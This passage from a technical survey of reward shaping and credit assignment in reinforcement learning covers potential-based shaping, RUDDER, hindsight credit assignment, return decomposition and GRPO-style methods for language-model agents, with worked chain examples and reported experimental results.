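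The adjustment worked less reliably when every step carried a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.95 and Q-values that start at zero, b has to be 1, which lowers the potential by 20. The agent then receives an extra 20 for entering any end state, even if the attempt only ran out of time. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to squares where an earlier attempt had timed out.

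Müller and Kudenko also tested neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent learned reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, performance stayed close to zero with b above zero.

#### What shaping saves

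Canonaco and colleagues prove that a potential close to V* speeds up *value iteration*, an algorithm that uses the task's known rules to recalculate the value of every state in repeated sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error from 1 to 0.01 can take about 458 sweeps. If the potential reduces the starting error to 0.1, about 229 are enough. This saves computation, but most agents are limited more by the number of attempts they can make.

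Canonaco and colleagues show that in policy gradient methods the potential acts as a baseline, like the average return that halved the noise in the earlier example. A good potential makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, but most of these methods already learn a value function for this purpose. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that if the agent had learned the shaped values V − Φ exactly, every TD error would be the same as without shaping. Shaping should therefore matter most early in training, when the agent's estimates are poor and the potential contains knowledge the agent lacks.

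The agent can also compute the potential from its own current value estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2025 study by Adamczyk and colleagues in which this helped learning in some environments and hurt it in others. They also cite 2023 work by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, who found that the effect of shaping depends on the structure of the task.

### End states and time limits

The proof requires a potential of zero wherever an attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this condition is not met. From a state with Φ = 0, one action leads to an end state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to an end state with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the two actions' rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

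The plain bonus on the chain is an example of this mistake. It is equivalent to using a potential of k/10 that keeps its value when the attempt ends, so the agent gains 0.1 for each right step and loses none of that reward after a failure.

Time limits cause the same problem less visibly. If training stops each attempt after a fixed number of steps, the agent may end in any state, and the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) rewards it for being in a high-potential state at that moment. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in the state where an attempt stops. That state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue through it.

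The leftover term may be too small to matter. Canonaco and colleagues prove that in tasks with a goal to reach, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit. In other tasks, the best policy stays best if the time limit is long enough. The length needed depends on how much better the best policy is than the second-best, because even a small leftover term can reverse their order when they are nearly equal.

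### Potentials that change, and advice about actions

A potential can change during training, for example because a person keeps revising it. The sum still collapses if each shaping reward uses the potential as it stands when the agent arrives in each of the two states,

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Modern systems often violate this condition. Many learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. The shaping rewards in it may come from an outdated potential and no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines which guarantees still hold with replay buffers, learned value estimates and rescaled rewards. Researchers don't yet know how fast a potential can change before learning becomes unstable.

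People also tend to give advice about actions, such as "turn left here", rather than about how good states are. A potential can depend on the action too, but the Q-values then shift by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the original ranking, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

Dynamic potential-based advice is a method that learns the potential from arbitrary advice during training. Its designers claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add back the current potential, which is no longer zero. Without this correction, bad advice can lead the agent to a worse policy. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only good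 advice. The corrected method kept the best policy the same, but good advice no longer made learning faster.

Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), adds the advice directly to the agent's preferences and gradually reduces its weight to zero, so the agent eventually learns from the task reward alone. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and the agent still found the best policy when the advice was misleading.

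#### Curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge

PIES did worse in a harder test, reported in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The agents played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so sparse that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. This *curiosity bonus* isn't potential-based and can distract the agent from the game. The paper compared agents that received the raw bonus with agents trained using several methods meant to keep the bonus from changing the goal.

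One earlier method gives the bonuses during the game and subtracts them all at the end. Because of discounting, the final deduction must be much larger than the bonuses. With γ = 0.99, a bonus given at the start of a 1,000-step game requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large. The agent never scored a point, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided the huge deduction, but the agents still scored less than with the raw bonus (p = 0.009 and 0.031 for two versions).

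PIES did well at first, then declined as the bonus approached zero halfway through training. The agent's final score was lower than with the raw bonus, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Fading out the bonus is reasonable when the agent needs help only at the start, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent apparently needs to keep exploring.

Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus and corrects it only where necessary. The agent estimates future game rewards and future bonuses separately. If the bonus would make an action look better than the agent's usual behaviour when the game reward alone would not, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this, and it raises the bonus in the opposite case. A version that phases in these corrections as the estimates improve scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038), and all versions of ADOPS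 scored higher than PIES.

ADOPS can produce step rewards that no potential could. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' converse, which concerns rewards that are safe in every environment, because ADOPS adapts its rewards to the agent's particular environment. Its guarantee therefore depends on the agent's value estimates, which are least reliable early in a game with sparse rewards. Results from one game are also not much evidence that the method works in general.

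### The same optimum, different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much potentials with the same guarantee can differ in practice, using two navigation tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. In the other, the barrier is a line of lava, which ends the attempt with no reward. The layout changes with every attempt, and the agent has 324 steps to reach the goal. It has no memory and sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

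All agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and had identical settings except for their step rewards. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, another on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and zero at end states. As a control, some agents received a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did 160 runs of 3 million steps each and registered the main comparisons in advance. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per number.

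| Step reward | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Plain bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The effect was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava task, and with the smaller view it slowed learning in the wall task (p = 0.002). This fits the argument about the ideal potential. The length of the shortest path is close to a full solution of the maze, and computing it requires a map that the agent never sees. The straight-line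 distance can be computed without a map, but reducing it often leads the agent into the barrier.

None of the 20 agents with the plain bonus learned either task. They went round in loops to collect it.

#### More deaths in the lava

Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of attempts in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

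As on the chain with a potential of −1, the potential is negative during the attempt and zero at the end, so any step into an end state gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gives about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. The total shaping reward is the same whether the attempt ends in lava or at the goal, so avoiding the lava is still optimal. But until an agent has found the goal, it gets a larger reward for dying than for moving closer. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so the agent may still behave dangerously during training.

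#### Runs that never learned

In the wall task with the smaller view, the agent never learned in three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, but it learned in every run without shaping. In the three failed runs, the agent went round in loops until time ran out on nearly every attempt.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of discounting. When the agent stands still, s′ equals s and the shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ is negative. With γ = 0.99, standing still at the starting distance earns the agent 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps, these rewards add up to 3.24 without discounting and about 0.96 with it, slightly less than the discounted total of 1 that every finished attempt receives. In the failed runs, attempts that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward than attempts that reached the goal (2.51 to 2.77, against 2.11 to 2.14).

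To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at end states, so that standing still earned a small negative reward instead of a positive one. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the positive reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. V − Φ may be too hard to learn from the agent's small view, because Φ depends on its position on a map it can't see. Or PPO's automatic rescaling of rewards may have interfered with the shaping. They tested neither possibility.

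## Spreading a final reward back over the steps that earned it

Shaping requires a potential function from the start, and a good one is already close to a solution of the task. *Reward redistribution* instead computes step rewards from finished attempts. Once an attempt ends, the algorithm splits the return among the steps so that the shares add up to the original total. Shares can be negative, so even when an attempt fails with a return of 0, the algorithm can reward the good steps and penalise the one that ruined it.

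The simplest split gives every step an equal share. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) compares its own method with one of this kind, called IRCR. On the ten-step chain, each step of a successful attempt gets 0.1 and each step of a failed attempt gets 0, even if the step was right. An action that occurs mostly in successes still gets a higher share on average, but the average can take many attempts to settle.

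### The ideal split

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER to find a better way to split the final reward across steps. They call two tasks *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Without discounting, any split that preserves the total reward of every attempt also preserves every policy's expected return. The same policies therefore remain optimal, even if the split does nothing to help learning.

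In the ideal split, the rewards still to come average zero after any action, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the average reward for step t is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where the Q-values are those of the original task under the current policy. The first step has no predecessor, so its reward is its whole Q-value.

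Take the ten-step chain and an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time. The right action at step k has a Q-value of 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, because the agent still has to make 10 − k right choices, and a wrong action has a Q-value of 0. The ideal split gives these rewards:

| Step | Q-value of the right action | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.043 | −0.387 |
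| 5 | 0.590 | 0.059 | −0.531 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | −0.900 |

After four right choices, the agent has collected 0.531. At the fifth step, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.059 and a 10% chance of losing 0.531, so the average reward for that step is zero. The rewards still add up to 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one.

The shares depend on how good the agent is. If it chose by coin flip, the first right step would get 1/512 and the last would get 1/2. If it never made a mistake, the first step would get the whole reward and the other nine would get nothing, because success would be certain from the start.

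From the second step on, the rewards in the table equal the advantages of the actions. A potential equal to the current policy's value function would produce the same rewards, apart from a constant 0.349 at the first step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping leaves the original late reward in place, so learning can still be exponentially slow. That objection applies to a poor potential, but the value function cancels nine tenths of the final reward. The more important difference between RUDDER and potential-based shaping is that RUDDER learns its step rewards from data and revises them as the policy changes.

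### Predicting the return

The ideal split requires the Q-values, which the agent doesn't have. RUDDER estimates the differences between them with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and can store information from earlier elements. The network trains on finished attempts and learns to predict the final return after each step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, so a step that raises it from 0.53 to 0.59 earns 0.06. The changes add up to the last prediction, and a correction at the end covers any difference between that prediction and the true return.

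This turns credit assignment into ordinary supervised learning, but it needs attempts with different outcomes, because there is nothing to predict if every attempt fails. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes a small implementation with 16 hidden units that starts training only after it has stored more than 256 attempts and encountered at least two different returns. RUDDER keeps attempts with surprising returns and trains on them more often, which helps it learn from rare successes once the agent has found some.

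If a network predicted the return afresh from each state, its errors would vary slightly from step to step, and each difference would become a spurious reward. An LSTM reduces this problem because its predictions tend to change only when it stores something new, so errors in consecutive predictions partly cancel. The network might also ignore the actions that mattered, because the last state often contains everything relevant to the return and the network could base its prediction on that state alone. RUDDER therefore gives the network the changes from one state to the next as input.

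### How well RUDDER works

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of a rival method. In the first, the agent could earn small rewards by running away from a bomb, or walk to it for an even chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. In the second, only the first decision mattered, but later random events added large, unrelated amounts to the final reward. In the third, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gave 50 immediately.

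RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible return in fewer attempts than all the other methods compared, at every delay tested (p < 10⁻⁸ in all three tasks). Its lead over TD learning with eligibility traces grew exponentially with the delay. In the third task it also outperformed potential-based shaping, even though the potentials came from RUDDER's reward redistribution.

The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and averaged three training runs per game. RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and it finished with the higher score in 29 games and the lower score in 23. Two equally good methods would split the games at least as unevenly as 29 to 23 about half the time, and at least as unevenly as 32 to 20 about one time in eight. But these counts don't reflect the size of the differences, and RUDDER's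 gains were considerable in four games selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling and Seaquest.

Training RUDDER's LSTM takes extra time, which may not be worthwhile when rewards aren't delayed, and the network has trouble with very long sequences. In the Atari games, it processed segments of 500 frames. Xiao and Yu left RUDDER out of their comparisons because a 2021 method called randomized return decomposition had consistently outperformed it.

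Recent papers use the idea without the original network. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the condition for an ideal split to segments of a language model's written reasoning. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) splits the outcome of a conversation among its turns. A turn gets credit when it raises an estimate of how well the conversation is going, and the last turn gets the outcome minus the credit already given.

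### Working backwards from the outcome

RUDDER looks at how each step changes the expected return. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely it makes each earlier action. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let h(a|s, outcome) be the probability that it took that action, given what happened later. By Bayes' rule,

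h(a|s, outcome) / π(a|s) = P(outcome|s, a) / P(outcome|s).

The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if it made the outcome less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

One version of the method multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which the reward arrived. It then averages the total over all attempts and adds the immediate reward to get the action's Q-value. On the chain, an agent can reach the last state only if its first choice was right. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11, for the right first action and 0 for the wrong one. About 34.9% of attempts succeed, so the averages are 0.387 and 0, which are the correct Q-values. Each success provides information about both actions, although the agent took only one.

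The method can also avoid crediting irrelevant actions. In the variation where only the first action matters, the ratio at every later step is exactly 1, so those later actions get no credit. If h is known exactly, this removes the noise they add to an ordinary policy gradient.

A second version uses the return as the outcome, and credits the action the agent took with

(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, return)) × return.

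In a successful attempt on the chain, every right action gets a credit of 1 − 0.9/1 = 0.1. The right first action leads to success 38.7% of the time, so its average credit is 0.039, which equals its true advantage. Subtracting the average return from the actual return would give the same average, but the credit would be 0.651 after a success and −0.349 after a failure. The hindsight estimate is 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so it varies a tenth as much.

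The chain also shows where this second version fails. A wrong action always leads to a return of 0, so it gets a credit of 0, although the true advantage of a wrong first action is −0.349. The theorem requires every return that is possible from a state to remain possible after each action there, but on the chain, success is impossible after a wrong action. The average update still makes right actions more likely, but it is only a tenth of the correct size.

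#### Learning the hindsight probabilities

A network can learn h from finished attempts by using the state and the outcome to predict which action the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that their algorithms handled small diagnostic tasks designed to isolate problems such as noisy rewards and states that look alike.

Bayes' rule suggests this could be difficult in longer tasks, because knowing h is equivalent to knowing how much each action changes the chance of the outcome. In the earlier on-track example, the ratio for a good first step is only about 1.005 when the attempt succeeds. A network would need very many attempts to distinguish that from 1, so Emadi's limit on judging early steps from outcomes also applies here.

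*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning h efficiently from limited data as an open question. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) adds that getting started can be hard when the initial policy's actions carry little information about the return. The probabilities also depend on the policy, so the network has to keep relearning them as the agent improves.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

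Suppose a shopper has a pile of receipts that list the items but show only the total price. If the baskets are varied enough, the shopper can work out what each item costs. But if bread and butter always appear together, the shopper can work out only their combined price, which is enough to price any basket with both but not one with bread alone.

Least-squares decomposition does the same with returns. It looks for a reward function r̂(s, a) whose sum over each attempt comes as close as possible to the observed return R, by minimising the total over all attempts of

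(r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²,

where H is the horizon. The fitted function can then supply step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. Randomized return decomposition reduces the cost by estimating the sum from a random sample of steps.

A perfect fit can still leave the reward delayed. On the ten-step chain, one perfect fit is the original reward, which gives 1 for the last right step and 0 for everything else. Another is the potential-based reward described earlier, which gives 0.1 for each right step and takes back the accumulated reward after a mistake. Both match every return, so the returns alone can't determine which one the algorithm finds.

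#### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies how much information is lost when only the total reward is known. Its result depends on *coverage*, or how well the data represent a new policy's behaviour. The coverage coefficient C, also called concentrability, is based on how often the new policy visits each state-action pair at each step, divided by how often the data-collecting policy does. C is the largest of these ratios, so a lower C means better coverage. If C = 2, the data-collecting policy visits every pair at least half as often as the new policy does.

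Earlier analyses tended to use a much stricter measure, which compares the frequencies of whole attempts. For example, a task might have twenty steps with two actions at each, where the actions don't affect the next state. If coin flips chose the actions in the data and the new policy always takes the first action, C is only 2. But the new policy's sequence of actions occurs in about one in a million of the recorded attempts.

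Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of state-action pairs is enough. With N attempts, a set of M candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and an allowed probability of failure δ, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / N).

The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with C and at most with the cube of the horizon H. Doubling the horizon could require up to eight times as many attempts.

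This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the data without cancelling elsewhere. For example, the fitted reward might be too high for an early step in every recorded attempt and too low for a later one by the same amount. The proof rules out most such cases using states that many attempts pass through. What happens after such a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. If the total error is small for nearly all of them, the beginnings must all have nearly the same error, and the endings must have nearly the opposite one. The errors will then also cancel for a new policy that combines them differently. Errors may still fail to cancel at states that are rare in the data, but the new policy visits those states at most C times as often as the recorded attempts do.

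To use this result, an algorithm can fit a reward model on half of the data, use it to label the steps in the other half, and then learn a policy as if those labels were real rewards. The data have to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, because otherwise it could choose one whose fitted rewards are too high. Jia and colleagues show that a more cautious method, which fits a separate reward model for each policy, needs the data to cover only the best policy.

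#### What the comparison leaves out

In this theorem, step data means the reward each step actually earned. On the chain, that would be nine zeros followed by a 1, which is no more useful than the final result. A teacher who can see that an early step makes success more likely gives a different kind of feedback, closer to an advantage.

The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee when C is large. On the chain, the agent can reach the last step only by getting all the earlier ones right. For the policy that always succeeds on a fifty-step chain, C is about 194 if the data come from an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time. If that agent chooses by coin flip, C is 2⁵⁰. This is the exponential growth in Emadi's objection. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of state-action pairs gives no advantage when a language model's steps are tokens, because each state then contains all the text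 so far, and covering the last state means covering the whole attempt.

### Exploring with only the final result

An agent that collects its own data can go looking for the situations it hasn't covered. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly

C_cov d H³ / ε²

attempts, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Here d reflects the complexity of the functions that the algorithm considers, and C_cov is the *coverability* of the task. A task has low coverability if some single distribution over state-action pairs would cover every policy well. The agent doesn't have to know this distribution.

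On the chain, the agent has either ended its attempt or is still going, with at most two actions available in each case. A uniform distribution over these four combinations has a coverage coefficient of at most 4 for every policy, however long the chain is. Data collected by choosing actions with coin flips have a coefficient of 2ⁿ for the successful policy, so choosing what to try can make an exponential difference.

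The algorithm evaluates possible step rewards and Q-values together. It favours combinations that match the observed returns, are consistent from one step to the next and predict a high return from the start. It then tries the policy that looks best under the chosen combination. If the actual returns are lower than predicted, they help rule that combination out.

The guarantee assumes that the candidate functions include good approximations of the true rewards and Q-values. It also assumes a set of functions rich enough to represent the result of working back one step from any candidate. Chen and colleagues can drop this second assumption if actions have predictable results. When results are unpredictable, the algorithm has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, so it can take a lot of computation despite the bound on attempts.

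#### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

It would be simpler to fit the step rewards to the returns and then explore as if the fitted rewards were correct. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which this never finds the best policy. The choice at the first step makes no difference, and at the second step the agent chooses between actions A and B. Two reward functions are possible:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B |
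|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent takes B, it gets 0.39 in total under both functions, so the data can't distinguish them. If the fit happens to select the alternative, B looks better than A, so the agent keeps taking B and never observes A's return of 0.40. It loses 0.01 per attempt however long it trains.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by being optimistic about the rewards as well. The highest possible return is 0.40 under the true reward function and 0.39 under the alternative, so the algorithm tries A and discovers which function is correct. Step feedback would have revealed this on the first attempt by showing a reward of 0.20 at step 1. A fixed dataset with enough examples of both actions would also reveal it, which is why fitting first works in Jia and colleagues' setting.

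#### When totals hide the answer

The same paper constructs a two-step task in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse. The agent has to find a hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions by choosing from a long list of candidate directions. Write x for the similarity between its choice a and v, which is 1 if they are identical. The average rewards at the two steps are

(1 + x + bonus) / 3 and (1 − x) / 3,

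where the bonus is positive only if the agent chose v itself.

With step feedback, the second reward shows how close the agent's guess was. The agent can combine the results of different guesses to work out v, and the number of attempts it needs grows only with d². With outcome feedback, the x terms cancel and the average return is 2/3 for every wrong choice, however close. The agent therefore has to try the candidates more or less one by one, and their number can grow exponentially with d. In the version Chen and colleagues use for their bound, 100 dimensions allow up to about 640 million candidates.

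This doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds. Each candidate is a different action, and different policies choose different candidates, so no single distribution can cover them all well. This makes the coverability as large as the list, so the polynomial bound allows exponentially many attempts. Step feedback makes the task easy because the rewards' simple structure lets the agent generalise from directions it has tried to ones it hasn't, but adding the rewards together destroys that structure. The task has only two steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from delay.

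### When the return is not a sum

Least-squares decomposition assumes that each step contributes to the return independently of the others. Suppose a baker chooses a large or small amount of flour, then a large or small amount of water, and the loaf succeeds only if the amounts match. If the baker chooses both at random, half the loaves succeed whichever amount of flour the baker uses, and the same is true for water. A method that scores the two choices separately therefore gives every option the same score.

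The problem goes away if the state at the second step records how much flour is in the bowl, because the score for the water can then depend on it. Any return can be written as a sum of per-step scores if the states record enough of the past. But more detailed states occur less often in the data, so the data covers them less well. If the states record the entire past, covering them requires covering whole attempts.

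Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, drop the assumption that the delayed reward is a plain sum of per-step rewards. They cite psychological research showing that people judging an experience give extra weight to its most striking moments. Their model, CoDeTr, predicts each step's reward from the steps so far and its weight from the whole sequence. The predicted return is the weighted sum of these rewards.

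CoDeTr was tested on simulated robots and other control tasks, with a reward every 5 to 500 steps and three runs per setting. When the delayed reward was a weighted sum that strongly favoured the best steps, methods that assumed equal weights did much worse, while CoDeTr still learned, and its weights peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards. When the delayed reward was the square of the total, with its sign preserved, CoDeTr beat most of the other methods, although its performance fell somewhat with longer delays. With a plain sum, it did about as well as the best existing methods and its weights stayed close to 1.

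CoDeTr also did best in a third setting, which summed the squares of the step rewards. But that is still a sum of separate contributions, so CoDeTr's advantage there must have another explanation. CoDeTr also loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it uses only the recent past when it labels steps for the agent, so the step rewards needn't add up to the observed reward.

Xiao and Yu still treat the return as the sum of the step rewards, but they don't assume those rewards are independent. They model the rewards with a *Gaussian process*, in which similar state-action pairs tend to have similar rewards. The target for each step is the return minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. Ordinary least squares is the special case with no correlations and no noise.

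The difference between target and prediction is the same at every step of an attempt, because it equals the return minus the total prediction. Xiao and Yu explain the benefit as pooling the errors of related steps, but there is only one error to pool. The correlations determine how large a correction each step gets. If there is little noise, two nearly identical steps each get about half the correction of a step that resembles no other.

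The method outperformed equal shares and randomized return decomposition on four simulated robots, with five runs each. The similarity measure that worked best on three of the robots worked worst on the fourth. Xiao and Yu chose these four because not every robot task suits a model of correlated rewards. The computation for each attempt grows with the cube of the attempt's length, so the method is slow on the long tasks where redistribution would be most useful.

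## Deciding which turns of a language-model agent deserve credit

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search query or a line of code, and then reads the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts typical attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition. An agent usually gets one verdict at the end of an attempt, such as whether the tests pass.

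In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish a task's horizon from the amount of text a model can read at once, since an agent can complete a long task by summarising as it goes. They find that a single verdict at the end of a task becomes less informative as the horizon grows, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. Several methods construct these signals from the final verdicts alone, and many of them modify an algorithm called GRPO.

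### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a policy gradient method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. PPO normally trains a second network to predict returns, which is expensive at the size of a language model and difficult when rewards are sparse. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, write the advantage of attempt j as

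Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every token the model wrote in attempt j then gets this advantage, and the algorithm makes the token more or less likely accordingly. As in PPO, a limit stops any one update from going too far. With the limits Yin and colleagues use, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

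Suppose two of eight attempts in a group succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token of a successful attempt gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the turn that solved the task. If an agent does forty turns of good work and then fails by deleting the wrong file, all forty-one turns get −0.58.

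The comparison is also a poor fit for later turns. A baseline of 0.25 is right for the start of the task, where a quarter of attempts succeed. But once an agent has found the bug and only has to submit the fix, success may be nearly certain. In that case, GRPO still gives submitting the fix an advantage of +1.73, even though its true advantage is close to zero.

#### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. At a success rate of 0.5%, this happens in about 96% of groups (0.995⁸). Doubling the group to sixteen attempts only reduces the share to 92%. Groups in which every attempt succeeds provide no learning signal either, so GRPO learns most from tasks that the model sometimes solves.

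Dividing the outcome more finely doesn't help with empty groups, which have no difference in outcome to divide, so the agent needs another source of reward. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short judgement of its progress before each action. A positive judgement adds 0.1 to the attempt's reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1, so two failed attempts can get different scores. These rewards aren't potential-based and could change which policy is best, so Wang and colleagues fade them out before training ends. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 83.6% of the time with GRPO, 92.2% when it also wrote the judgements, and 95.3% when the judgements counted towards the reward. Writing the judgements therefore accounted for most of the gain.

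### Fresh rollouts from the middle of an attempt

The most direct way to evaluate a turn is to run the rest of the task many times from just before it and from just after it. According to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO (2024) estimates values this way, replacing PPO's value network with averages over extra rollouts that branch off at intermediate states. If 30% of rollouts succeed from before a turn and 50% from after it, the turn's estimated advantage is 0.2.

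This takes a lot of computation for an agent. Running eight rollouts from every turn of a 40-turn attempt would add over 6,000 turns, more than 150 times the length of the attempt. Eight rollouts also give a rough estimate. When about half of rollouts succeed, measuring a turn's advantage with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 rollouts from each of the states before and after it.

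Branching is fairly simple in a maths problem, where the state is the text so far and the model can reread it. An agent's state also includes the files it has edited or the items in its shopping basket. To branch from turn 20, the experimenter has to restore these to how they were at that turn.

### Comparing turns from the same state

In 2025 Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO, which avoids extra rollouts by finding states that several attempts already share. All attempts at an ALFWorld task start in the same room, and many pass through the same places. GiGPO groups the turns at which the agent saw the same observation. Within each group, it standardises the discounted returns that followed those turns, as GRPO does for whole attempts, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage with a fixed weight.

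Suppose that, in the group of eight attempts with two successes, four attempts reach the same kitchen. Three open the fridge, and two of those succeed. The fourth opens the oven and fails. If each attempt ends one turn later, GiGPO's step-level advantage is +1 for the two successes and −1 for the two failures, because half of the four attempts succeed.

The baseline is now specific to the state, and opening the fridge gets more credit on average than opening the oven. But the attempt that opened the fridge and failed later gets the same −1 as the one that opened the oven, because GiGPO still bases each action's credit on what happened in that attempt. It also can't compare actions from a state that occurs only once.

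### Hindsight from the model itself

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hindsight ratio of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which divides the probability of an action given the outcome by its original probability. Learning the probability given the outcome normally requires training another network. Its method, HCAPO, instead shows the language model the successful final state and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This takes about 8.3% of training time because the model processes existing text without generating more.

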